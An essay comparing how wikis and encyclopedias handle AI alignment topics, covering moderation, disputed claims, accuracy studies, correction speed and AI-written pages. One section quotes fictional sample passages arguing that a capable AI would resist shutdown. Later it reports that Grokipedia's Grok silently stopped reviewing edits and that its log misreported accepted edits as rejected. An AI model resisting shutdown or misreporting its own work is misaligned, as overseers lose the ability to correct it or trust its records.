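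Habryka's approach to moderating the forum as a whole resembles case law. The 2025 post announced a three-year ban for Said Achmiz, a prominent and very critical commenter, and explained at length what precedent the decision set. Habryka had worked on the problem for around a hundred hours in almost each of the previous seven years. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) argued that the ban contradicted LessWrong's values, since the community prides itself on making people defend their arguments and Achmiz was unusually good at finding weak ones.

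The ban concerned comments, but the same staff also have the final say over wiki pages. Their defenders can point out that no rulebook anticipates every dispute, and that critics can respond to a published explanation. Users also have some power, since they voted for the site's relaunch under Habryka and could take their writing elsewhere if they lost confidence in the staff. But few people would leave a forum over one paragraph on a wiki page, so this is a fairly weak check on any single decision.

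Unwritten practice can also treat people unequally unintentionally. In 2026 LessWrong's staff acknowledged enforcing an earlier restriction on AI-written posts mostly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. They replaced it with an explicit rule that AI-written text must go in labelled blocks, and said they would apply the same automatic check to both groups. The wiki could get some of this benefit without a long rulebook if staff posted a short public reason in a page's discussion section whenever they overruled an editor.

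## Which model handles disputed alignment claims best

LessWrong's staff have to work out what editors disagree about before they can give a good reason for overruling one of them. For example, two people who dispute the claim that a sufficiently capable AI would by default resist shutdown might be disagreeing about any of three things.

Editors who disagree about whether an AI would resist shutdown by default may mean different things by the claim. "Resist" could mean locking the engineers out of the server room, or only preferring plans in which the AI happens to stay on. "By default" could mean without any special training, or after the training that developers already give their chatbots. Or the editors may agree on the meaning but disagree about whether the claim is true. They may also disagree about how much space to give an objection, such as whether Yann LeCun's doubts deserve a sentence,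 a section or nothing.

When editors disagree about what a term means, they can give each meaning its own name, and neither side has to lose. When they disagree about whether a claim is true, evidence may eventually settle it, but until then a reference work can only report the dispute. No experiment on an AI will settle how much space each view should get, so someone has to decide or the editors have to agree on a rule.

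No model is best at handling all three kinds of dispute. Signed entries are best at explaining why people disagree about whether a claim is true, and Wikipedia has the best way to argue about how much space to give a claim. Disputes over meaning are easiest to fix on a site where anyone can start a page, although LessWrong's best-known dispute of that kind did not go smoothly.

### One claim on four pages

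The first three passages below are fictional. They apply each model's rules to the shutdown claim to show what the rules encourage, though a real writer could do much better or worse. For the wikitag, LessWrong already has a page that makes the claim.

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rules, a named expert might write:

> Whether a capable AI would resist shutdown is controversial. Omohundro (2008) argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The argument assumes an agent that plans ahead to achieve a fixed goal. Critics doubt that current training methods produce such agents.

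The reader learns which assumption the disagreement depends on and can use that to judge a new experiment. But the passage doesn't show how many researchers hold each view, and it probably omits arguments that have only appeared on forums. The expert may well have an opinion, but the rules discourage authors from arguing their own case, so a reader who wants to know it has to look up the expert's name.

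On an author-owned page with rival lenses, the main tab might read:

> An AI with any goal will also aim to stay on, even if nobody programs it to. Once it is clever enough to understand the off switch, it will see that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal.

Another researcher might add a second tab:

> I don't expect AIs to resist being shut down. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people give bad ratings to chatbots that ignore instructions. That pressure starts long before the AI is clever enough to hide anything.

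Each view is written by someone who holds it, so both camps should recognise their own position. But the second author does not answer the first. One writes about an AI that already has a fixed goal and the other about whether training would produce such an AI, and readers have to notice the difference themselves. Other users' likes determine which tab comes first, and someone who reads only that tab will not learn that anyone disagrees.

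Wikipedia's article might say:

> Several AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have argued that advanced AI systems may resist shutdown. Yann LeCun has rejected this, arguing that machines will have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

Footnotes would let the reader check both statements. The passage names the two sides but explains little, and the ban on original research makes this hard to fix. An editor who noticed that the two men were assuming different kinds of AI could not add this without citing a reliable source.

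How much space Bengio and LeCun each get depends on Wikipedia's due weight rule. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, regards that rule as a departure from its original idea of neutrality. In his 2002 draft of the neutrality policy, he told editors to represent every side fairly and never hint that one was correct. By that standard, giving Bengio four sentences and LeCun one would hint that Bengio was right. The older rule is more favorable to minority views, but it gives editors little help in deciding which of several dozen views on AI risk count as sides.

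LessWrong's wikitag on the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, lists "preventing itself from being shut off" among the goals such an AI would have. It does not attribute the claim or mention that some researchers reject it. Stating the claim this way helps readers follow arguments on LessWrong, because it shows what regular users take for granted.

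Dissent does appear further down, in the list of tagged posts. One of them, "Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation" (2015), has 349 comments, which suggests that people found plenty to argue about. But its score is −5, and a newcomer who has just read the description has little reason to open a post with a negative score.

For this claim, the signed entry is the most useful of the four to a newcomer because it states that researchers disagree and explains why. Adding a sentence from Wikipedia's version that names living researchers on each side would improve it.

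### What a vote on a claim measures

None of these pages shows how strongly people believe the claim. Arbital tried to show this with "claims", propositions that readers could vote on. Its help page describes two kinds of vote. On a page titled "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", readers would mark on a bar how probable they thought this was. On a page titled "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin", they would mark their agreement or disagreement instead, since the question is what countries ought to do. Readers could hover over a cluster of votes to see who had cast them.

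Voting on a claim was separate from liking the page. According to the help page, readers should like a page that did its job well even if they thought its conclusion was wrong. The example was a long post that cited various studies to argue that humans do not cause global warming. On a page about shutdown, a sceptic could like a clear explanation and still give the claim a probability of 5%. LessWrong's original wiki had nothing so precise. However, the forum once let users embed predictions in posts, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* announced that this nearly identical feature was coming back under Arbital's name.

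Arbital's users soon found that good claims were hard to write. Ted Sanders, one of the voters, complained that the word "many" in one claim could mean 5, 50 or 500, so other people's votes gave him no reason to change his own beliefs. Another user, Eric B, thought all the claims on the site had this problem. After voting on one about a colony on Mars, Eric B said it could be read as a handful of different claims, some much more likely than others, and suggested a queue where people could ask questions before voting opened.

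Somebody then posted a claim on Arbital that claims are "significantly more useful" when they are fairly unambiguous. A footnote defined "significantly more useful" as at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models. One participant replied that the 30% figure didn't make much sense, and another admitted that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected.

The shutdown claim would have been just as awkward. Suppose 20 people vote on it, and all of them think a capable AI is 90% likely to prefer plans in which it stays on and 20% likely to lock the engineers out. Ten read "resist" in the weaker sense and vote 90%, while the other ten read it in the stronger sense and vote 20%. The average is 55%, a figure none of them believes, and the bar shows two clusters far apart. A visitor would conclude that the experts were deeply divided about AI, when they had only read "resist" in two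 different ways.

Better wording would fix that problem, but the result would still depend on who voted. After its mathematics project stalled, Arbital's team turned to claims and hoped mainly to attract the rationalist community around LessWrong, where many people were already worried about AI. If 16 members of that community voted 80% and four outsiders voted 10%, the average would be 66%. With four members and 16 outsiders, it would be 24%, though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

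The names are therefore more informative than the average. A reader could see that a particular researcher had voted 80%, or that no prominent sceptic had voted at all. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out a range of possibilities without naming dissenters, so readers do not get this information. But when votes are public, a junior researcher may not want to disagree with someone who might offer them a job.

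### From paperclips to squiggles

Most people who tell the paperclip maximizer story imagine that somebody instructed the AI to make paperclips. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that this was a misunderstanding. In his version, the developers aim for a more sensible goal, but training leaves the AI with one that seems arbitrary to humans, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes. Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when people give an AI the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they tried to give it.

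The complaint surprised people who thought they knew the paperclip story. In January 2023, LessWrong user No77e asked *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, pointing out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos both used the usual kind of example. In the comments, people explained the intended meaning, and one person wondered why Yudkowsky had waited about a decade to correct the mistake.

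Raymond Arnold, a member of LessWrong's team, renamed the page and replaced paperclips with squiggles through much of its text. LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, has a copy of the page titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The edit history there shows that the new version at first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment. A later edit changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. This was an improvement, because readers could now see that the claim rested on one person's account of what he had meant about twenty years earlier.

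The page's account of who invented the idea also changed. It first credited a 2003 paper by Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally a message that Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list. The credit affects the argument over the name because, if Bostrom thought of the example first, it is less clear why Yudkowsky's intention should decide what it means. Somebody responding to No77e's question also pointed out that Wikipedia credited Bostrom, as its sourcing rules would lead one to expect when the choice is between a published paper and a mailing list.

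In the comments under the LessWrong page, one user accepted that the new name might spread awareness of squiggles but thought that "epistemically this makes no sense", because the two terms now referred to different ideas and a word's origin did not determine its meaning. A second user agreed and thought paperclips were a good story for beginners, but had not seen any argument that an AI would be more likely to make squiggles than anything else.

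The name stayed but does not seem to have caught on. By mid-2025, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* page listed 42 posts, of which 25 had some form of "paperclip" in the title and none had "squiggle".

The objectors had the better argument. A newcomer who meets "paperclip maximizer" in a book needs to know what the term probably means there, and Yudkowsky's intention belongs in a historical note. Arnold included one, so readers can at least learn both meanings. Separate pages would have been clearer, and LessWrong later acquired a second page almost by accident when it imported Arbital. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the term as an agent that takes whatever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Both camps could use this definition because it leaves open how the AI came to have that goal.

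### Who gets a row in the table

Wikipedia's article on "P(doom)" involves disputes over what the term means and how to divide the article's space. The term is shorthand for the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. By late 2026, the article had a table of estimates from 39 people, with LeCun's below 0.01% and Yudkowsky's above 95%.

These numbers often should not be compared because they cover different outcomes, timeframes and conditions. Paul Christiano's 50% covers any way in which humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he put the chance of extinction at about 20%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade of 2026. Geoffrey Irving's 50% assumes that artificial superintelligence is built. Wikipedia's editors explain these differences in notes, and the article mentions critics who consider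 the term too ambiguous to be useful, but many readers will look only at the percentages.

The table is also misleading about how common each view is. Thirteen of the 39 people put the probability at 50% or more, not counting those who gave a wide range. In a 2023 survey that the article cites, the median AI researcher gave 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. People become known for their P(doom) partly because the number is striking, so a list of well-known estimates will overrepresent striking ones.

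It is also not obvious who belongs in the table. Bengio, a live streamer called Destiny, and the founder of the voice-generation site 15.ai each get one row, and the founder's row cites posts on X. A person's own post is good evidence of what that person believes, but not that an encyclopedia should report it. Under due weight, the survey should probably be more prominent than the table.

Wikipedia's editors argued more openly about "TESCREAL", an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed in 2023. It stands for seven ideologies, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres regard these ideologies as connected and believe they grew out of eugenics. Many of the people they criticise work on AI risk. In November 2023, editors decided against a separate article on the subject and merged it into Gebru's biography.

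The discussion then moved to Wikipedia's *Talk:Timnit Gebru*. The editor Avatar317 wanted to cite a critical Medium piece by the sociologist James Hughes, because it was the only source that did more than mention that Gebru and Torres used the acronym. Innisfree987 objected that Hughes had published it himself, and that Wikipedia bans self-published sources about living people, even if the author is an expert. Avatar317 replied that Hughes was criticising a theory, not a person. Innisfree987 thought a source portraying Gebru as a conspiracist was plainly about her.

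Avatar317 preferred leaving TESCREAL out to including it without the criticism. A third editor leaned towards leaving it out too if the only sources were the Medium piece and an opinion column in the *Financial Times*. Innisfree987 kept a mention based on the *Financial Times*, but shortened it and removed its heading because the longer version gave a single source undue weight.

For a while, the biography described Gebru's criticism of other people without their reply. Each step followed the rules, but the result was lopsided because only one side had appeared in a newspaper. The coverage improved after more people wrote about the subject. The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper in April 2024, and other writers responded to it. By 2026 TESCREAL had its own article again, which included several critics, among them Hughes.

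This is roughly what to expect from Wikipedia's method. Its editors are slow to give fair treatment to a view that few reliable publications have discussed, but they know to look for such coverage and can change their decision when they find it. LessWrong's staff could have included Hughes's reply in an afternoon, or left it out permanently.

In the 2024 essay that criticised how Wikipedia's editors choose their sources, TracingWoodgrains also accused a longtime administrator of working behind the scenes to shape the public image of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. TracingWoodgrains warns readers that they are hearing from a close onlooker with strong opinions. Judging the accusation fairly would require the administrator's account and a comparison of the disputed edits with their sources, so it is weak evidence about whether Wikipedia's article on LessWrong is biased.

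### Would opponents write a fairer page together?

Studies of many articles at once are a better guide to bias than any single quarrel. The best-known ones are about American politics.

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* articles on the same political topics. They looked for 1,000 phrases that members of one party in Congress used much more than members of the other. Republicans tended to say "death tax", for example, while Democrats said "estate tax". They treated an article as slanted towards the party whose phrases it used more, and measured its bias as the size of that slant in either direction.

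Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased overall. About 73% of Wikipedia's articles contained at least one of the phrases, compared with 34% of Britannica's. However, Wikipedia's articles were much longer, and bias per word was almost the same. The gap between paired articles was smaller when editors had revised the Wikipedia article more often.

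Britannica's experts therefore did better partly by writing less. This helps readers who finish the whole article, but it does not show that experts choose their words more fairly. The measure also does not test whether the middle position is correct, since an article could use both parties' phrases equally and still be wrong about the tax.

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from how much they had contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and estimated each article's quality with an automated system. Articles with a balanced mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors tended to be better than those whose editors all leaned the same way or were mostly moderate.

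The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in science articles. Mixed teams argued longer on talk pages, focused more on substance and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. This fits the suggestion that two referees who disagree might be better for an alignment page than two neutral ones. But the researchers did not assign editors to articles, so part of the effect may be that good articles attracted a wider range of people. The quality scores also reflect features such as structure and references, and an article can do well on both while treating one side badly.

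Later work suggests that mixed teams do not work mainly by changing people's minds. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2021), in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, studied how contributions to Wikipedia's political articles became more moderate over time. They attributed 80% to 90% of the change to changes in who contributed, as the most biased editors became less active, and the rest to editors moderating their own contributions.

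That is worrying for a small field. Thousands of people know enough to take over when a partisan gives up on an article about Congress, but a page on corrigibility may become one-sided if the only sceptic editing it gives up. More revisions won't help if they all come from the same camp.

Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies on alignment pages. American politics has two large parties and a public record of how their members talk, but views on alignment are harder to place on a single scale. LeCun and Gebru, for example, both criticize the usual case for worrying about superintelligence, but for such different reasons that putting them at the same end of a scale would hide most of what they think. And many alignment topics have no Britannica article to compare with.

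The finding about mixed teams probably carries over best, because it depends more on people having opposing views than on those views being political. A small wiki cannot count on opponents turning up, though, since even Rolf H Nelson's request on Wikipedia brought in no third opinion. An editor who wants a sceptic's help will usually have to choose and invite one.

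## Which model is more accurate and stays up to date

A page that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun both call fair could still be wrong. It might give the wrong year for an experiment. It might leave out the most important experiment and mislead readers even though every sentence is true. Or it might have been right in 2024 but be out of date now. A referee can catch a wrong date or a missing experiment before publication, but can't check the page against results that come later.

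Experts seem to make somewhat fewer errors than volunteers, though the gap is smaller than most people expect. Openly edited sites have a bigger advantage in keeping a page current than experts have in accuracy, at least when enough people read the page. Machine-written encyclopedias can correct a page within minutes, but the best-known one stopped doing so for five months in 2026 without notice to readers.

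### Forty-two pairs of science articles

In December 2005 the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, probably the best-known comparison of Wikipedia with an expert-written encyclopedia. The journal's news staff chose subjects from across the sciences and took an article on each from the websites of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They sent 50 pairs of articles to specialists without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The staff then counted the factual errors, important omissions and misleading statements that the reviewers reported.

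| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies of all kinds | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept | 4 | 4 |
| Inaccuracies in the article on Dmitri Mendeleev | 19 | 8 |
| Average per article without Mendeleev | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Wikipedia had 32% more inaccuracies than Britannica. Without one bad article, on the chemist who helped create the periodic table, the difference falls to 24%. With only 42 pairs of articles, the true gap could easily be larger or smaller. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia article they read confusing and badly organised, which a count of inaccuracies doesn't capture.

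Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a full retraction from *Nature*. It called the announcement that Wikipedia "comes close" misleading, since Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also objected to the texts the reviewers had been given. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then marked it down for omitting subjects that the rest of the article covered. Another received passages from two articles, which *Nature*'s staff had joined with a clause they wrote themselves.

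Britannica's editors also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer thought Britannica had misspelled the name of the Italian town Crotone, but the spelling was correct. Others counted differences of opinion as mistakes. For instance, one reviewer objected that the article on the Haber-Bosch process described the reaction in words instead of giving the chemical equation.

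Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. Its editors agreed that they had not checked the reviewers' claims, but pointed out that this applied equally to both encyclopedias, and that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia an entry came from. In a few cases, the editors had used excerpts, from both sources, to make the lengths comparable. They also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

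Blind review is a good answer to the charge of bias. If about half the complaints against Britannica were mistaken, about 62 would remain. Correcting only Britannica's total would probably exaggerate the gap, because the same reviewers read both articles and are likely to have made similar mistakes about Wikipedia. Halving Wikipedia's total of 162 as well gives 81, still about a third more than Britannica's.

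*Nature*'s answer works less well for omissions. Cutting two articles to the same length is unfair to one that covers the missing subject in a later section that was cut. The published totals also combine omissions with factual errors, so readers can't tell from them whether Wikipedia's volunteers got more things wrong or left more things out.

One of *Nature*'s reviewers objected to the term "early *Homo sapiens*" and wanted *Homo heidelbergensis*. Britannica's editors replied that experts use both. A comparison of alignment articles would run into more disputes like this. For example, reviewers who define corrigibility differently might find errors in each other's preferred versions of a page.

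The results are also more than twenty years old and cover subjects that far more people understand than alignment. The comparison is still evidence against assuming that open pages are unreliable or that signed ones are nearly free of mistakes.

### How long a correction takes

The reviewers for *Nature* did not consider how quickly each encyclopedia could update an article. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told the journal that this speed was Wikipedia's strongest point. It matters more for an article on alignment, a field that is still changing, than for one on a historical figure such as Mendeleev.

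The time it takes to correct a stale page is the sum of three delays:

*total delay = waiting for an acceptable source + waiting for somebody to notice + waiting for approval*

Suppose a researcher named Dana runs an experiment in January and finds that her theory about AI confessions was wrong. She posts the result on a forum that week, and a journal publishes it in September. By then several reference works have repeated her original theory.

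Dana already knows about the mistake, and on LessWrong she can correct the wikitag the day she posts, without an outside source or approval. If she has lost interest in the subject, the page could stay wrong until another user happens to read both it and her new post.

Wikipedia's editors could immediately add that Dana has changed her mind, because her own post is good evidence of what she believes. They would probably wait for the journal to publish the experimental result before adding it. After that, any editor can change most articles without asking anyone, so the remaining delay depends on how many informed people read the page.

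A Stanford Encyclopedia author could use the same journal paper. But if new findings appear at random times and the author revises the entry only every four or five years, the average wait for the next routine revision will be two to two and a half years. Refereeing adds to the wait, though a complaint from Dana could prompt an earlier correction.

When one author owns a page, all three delays depend on that person. This can be the fastest arrangement, because an attentive owner needs nobody's permission, but updates stop if the owner leaves.

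Arbital lost nearly everyone at once when its makers gave up in 2017, and its alignment pages remained largely as their authors had written them. LessWrong's users can now edit those pages, but the staff hold changes to the best ones to a higher standard, which makes outdated sentences harder to remove from the pages newcomers are most likely to read.

Some of those pages have aged well anyway. An explanation of why a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal does not depend on which models companies are selling. Examples, and names such as "context disaster", go out of date sooner. An editor who wants a page to last can keep the argument separate from the examples, so that a later editor can replace the examples without changing the argument.

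Wikipedia's record on alignment is mixed, because editors can change a page in seconds but need a reason to look at it. Somebody was keeping the table in its P(doom) article current, since by late 2026 it included Evan Hubinger's estimate for the decade after 2026. But the talk-page discussion of sceptical views in the AI alignment article went two years without an edit.

In 2005 Jimmy Wales had a plan to keep Wikipedia fast without making it less reliable. Once an article was good enough, Wikipedia would mark its current version as stable. Editors would work on a separate live version, which would replace the stable one once it was significantly better. This could suit a page on AI deception, where some readers want a checked account and others want the latest results. Somebody would still have to decide when to replace the stable version, and a small wiki might not do so for years.

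### Grokipedia

An AI that reads every new paper and corrects pages by itself could shorten all three delays. Grokipedia is the most prominent attempt so far. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and accepts or rejects the changes that readers suggest.

Much of Grokipedia's original text came from Wikipedia, which Musk considered too liberal. Wikipedia's licence permits this reuse. *What did Elon change?* (2025) describes the launch version as drawing heavily on Wikipedia and being more likely to cite questionable sources. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that where the launch articles differed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked support or references, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

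Grokipedia has since moved away from its model. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) cites a study that found that about a third of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, while the rest were substantially rewritten. For their own study, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026, and classified nearly 600,000 citations by type.

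| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Journalism, share of all citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic work, share of all citations | about 27% | about 10% |
| Academic work, average share in science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |
| Companies' own publications, average share in science and technology articles | 11% | 19% |

User-generated material, such as forum comments and personal blogs, also made up almost five times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations. That would be a bad sign in most subjects, but it could be an improvement in alignment, where a reference work that ignores forums misses part of the debate. The larger share of company publications is more worrying. An AI company's report on its own safety method is useful evidence of what the company did, but a page also needs an outside view of whether the method worked.

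Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the articles were accurate or whether each source supported the sentence that cited it. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found that Grokipedia's biographies of US politicians lean further towards their subjects' own politics than Wikipedia's do.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) checked the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of himself sentence by sentence. Wikipedia's had about 700 words and no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events, underplayed important ones and left out all criticism of his work. Grokipedia's had about 5,600 words and 32 errors, or roughly one every 175 words. Another Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name.

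Adair, who founded PolitiFact, thought Grok had invented the information in only seven of the 32 cases. He also found that it added material and context that Wikipedia often lacks. One biography is weak evidence about millions of other articles, but it shows why counting errors is not enough. Wikipedia's article was more accurate partly because it was one-eighth as long, and it still gave readers a poor idea of which parts of his career mattered.

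In Grokipedia's first few months, Grok usually took about three minutes to decide on a suggested edit. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions and then approving them itself.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in late April. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined more than 225,000 suggestions on about 34,500 pages and found no decisions after that point, with about 13,000 suggestions still awaiting review. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the articles' text.

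They tested the system with an easy, widely reported fact, that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had begun selling shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested adding it to the SpaceX article, but it was still missing in August. Updates resumed in late September, about five months after they had stopped.

The site's log of changes was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it began listing many accepted suggestions as rejected because the software could no longer find the passages that readers had highlighted. In several cases the articles still contained the changes. The log would therefore have misled anyone trying to learn why Grok had accepted or refused a correction.

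When a volunteer stops editing Wikipedia, the others can continue. Grokipedia had only one editor, so when that editor stopped, thousands of people could see that pages were out of date but none of them could fix one. An author-owned page has much the same weakness when its author leaves, but at Grokipedia the problem affected about six million articles on the same day.

Stale text can also spread into chatbots' answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of other AI systems, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's share was small, but a reader who asks a chatbot a question may never learn that the answer came from a page nobody could correct.

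### What a newer model would fix

Grokipedia's mistakes are not a good measure of what AI could do in late 2026, because they depend on how xAI instructs and runs Grok. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) publishes its whole method, so its results are easier to interpret. In the study, language models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model then split each article into up to ten claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

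For gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 68.4% of the claims were true and 1.2% were false. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%. At these rates, only about one in eight articles with ten claims would contain a claim that Wikipedia contradicted.

Current language models would probably do better than these figures suggest, since they are much stronger and can search for sources while they write. Using Wikipedia as the answer key also makes any model look worse on recent events. If a model correctly reported a result that Wikipedia's editors had not yet added, the checker would count the claim as unverifiable, or as false if Wikipedia still had the old result.

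Saeed and Razniewski's more focused runs covered three test topics and two control topics, none of them about AI. Alignment would be a hard topic because a model trained on thousands of forum posts may fluently reproduce their usual assumptions, and a checker with only published sources could not tell a widely held view from one that a few popular writers repeat.

Better models will make fewer factual mistakes, but somebody will still have to decide what a page should cover and answer for it when a reader objects. In *LLMpedia*'s tests, articles written from memory were more factual than those of Grokipedia, even though Grokipedia is larger and apparently drew on outside text. The way a publisher runs a model can matter as much as the information it learned in training.

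### Claude as a grader

The Longterm Wiki uses a language model in a smaller role. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit led by Ozzie Gooen, launched the wiki in 2025 to help people decide which AI safety work to fund or do. By February 2026 it had about 550 pages. A small editorial team controls the content, but Anthropic's model Claude scores each main page out of 100 and rates qualities such as rigour and completeness. The software does not let anyone set a score by hand.

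Automatic grading is useful only if a page's score tracks whether the page is right. It is attractive because no small team can reread 550 pages every month, and because it stops an editor from quietly raising the score of a favourite page.

The wiki's page about itself is a reason for doubt. The wiki's instructions describe a rating of 7 out of 10 as exceptional, yet Claude gave this page at least 7 on four of the six scales, including 7.5 for rigour, even though it had no footnotes. The page also listed Arbital as an example of ownership by committee failing, which does not fit Arbital's alignment pages, since Yudkowsky wrote most of them. Someone who had used Arbital might have questioned that at once.

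In a plainer mistake, the page's stored data gave the title "Anthropic 2024 paper" to a link to Wikipedia's article on AI safety. Readers would not have seen this, because the link's visible text was "Wikipedia", but a program that relied on the stored title would have credited Anthropic with an article written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info* shows that a recently edited page can contain old information. It was last edited on 2 February 2026, but it reported "280+" published answers and hundreds of drafts, the same figures that AISafety.info had announced at its soft launch in October 2023. "280+" may still have been true, but it didn't show whether the project had grown in the two years since. The page also dated a writing event "October 6-9" without giving the year.

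Claude rightly gave that page a low score, 45, but an editor can't tell from the score which sentence to fix. LessWrong's flags for particular jobs help more with that. A model would probably be more useful if it marked the figure of 280 for someone to check.

The same page describes a more cautious use of AI at AISafety.info. The site's chatbot uses an answer written by a person when one exists and otherwise writes its own. Readers get reviewed answers to common questions and at least some answer to unusual ones, with a warning that the chatbot will sometimes make things up.

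### Who may approve machine-written text

Wikipedia blocks AI-written submissions, according to DiResta and Robertson, although Adair reported in November 2026 that Wikipedia's editors were still debating how and when to use AI. LessWrong is more permissive and allows AI-written text in posts if it is in labelled blocks.

The strongest reason for a ban is the shortage of people to check the text. Someone with a cheap model could submit a thousand articles in an afternoon. If each had ten claims and the model did as well as gpt-5-mini, volunteers would face about 3,200 claims that existing Wikipedia content didn't support, including about 120 that it contradicted. A newer model would reduce these numbers, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot because everything around them would be correct.

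Editors also need to be able to question whoever added the text. When David Gerard objected to preprints, Sören Mindermann could defend some and remove others, but someone who pastes in a model's text may not know why it cites a particular source.

A ban on model-written text also protects other people's models. Developers train language models partly on Wikipedia, and Saeed and Razniewski used it to check one. If models wrote a large part of Wikipedia, a model's false claim could enter an article, which could then appear to confirm the same claim from a later model.

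Opponents of a ban can reply that Wikipedia has relied on software for years. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, bots made about 16% of the edits to the English edition by 2009, mostly for narrow tasks such as undoing vandalism. A ban is also hard to enforce against people who use a good model and don't admit it, and it deprives honest editors of a tool that could help them. Refusing that help does the most harm on neglected pages. Perhaps no volunteer has time to compare an article on corrigibility with every new paper, but a model could do it overnight.

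These arguments conflict less if Wikipedia separates finding a problem from changing the text. An AI model could post a note on an article's talk page that a cited result has been overturned, with a link to the new paper. An editor would then read the paper and write the correction. Approval would take slightly longer than Grokipedia's three minutes, but the delay before anyone noticed the error, usually the longest delay on an obscure page, would almost disappear.

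There is some evidence that current models could sort the easy cases from the hard ones. Mehdizadeh and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 to classify their citations and compared its answers with those of Claude Opus 5 on a sample of 400. The two models agreed on about 82%. Two people then checked 150 of the citations on which the models agreed. These two checkers gave the same answer on 135, and Gemini's answer matched theirs on 134 of those.

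On 50 citations where the models disagreed, the two people agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Judging whether a source supports a claim about alignment is harder than classifying the source, so a result of 134 out of 135 is unlikely on that task. But a volunteer with one free hour could sensibly start with the citations on which the models disagree.

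## Which model gets people to write

An AI model might flag every outdated sentence on a wiki overnight, but a volunteer would still need to find time to correct them. Most small reference works have too few volunteers with that time, regardless of who may edit.

Letting more people edit a page does not seem to produce much more text by itself. Arbital invited the public to write about mathematics and ended up with about a dozen regulars. Anyone with an account could edit the EA Forum's wiki, but one paid editor wrote more than half of it. Paying people clearly gets them to write. Readers, colleagues and specific requests also seem to matter, but the evidence that permission is not enough is stronger than the evidence about which of these incentives works best.

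### Arbital's missing writers

Alexei Andreev, who wrote Arbital's original code, recounted the site's history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018), mostly from memory. Yudkowsky proposed the project to him in the summer of 2014. Andreev found that nearly all earlier attempts to organise knowledge online had died, and declined. In January 2015, after failing to come up with a good startup idea, he agreed, reasoning that at worst the result would be a tool for Yudkowsky alone.

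Yudkowsky designed Arbital, and the plan was to solve five problems roughly in order: explaining concepts, hosting debates, notifying users of things they would want to see, rating pages, and rating users through karma. When the site launched privately for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the end of 2015, Andreev hoped people other than Yudkowsky would finally start using it, but the institute's other staff took many months to do so.

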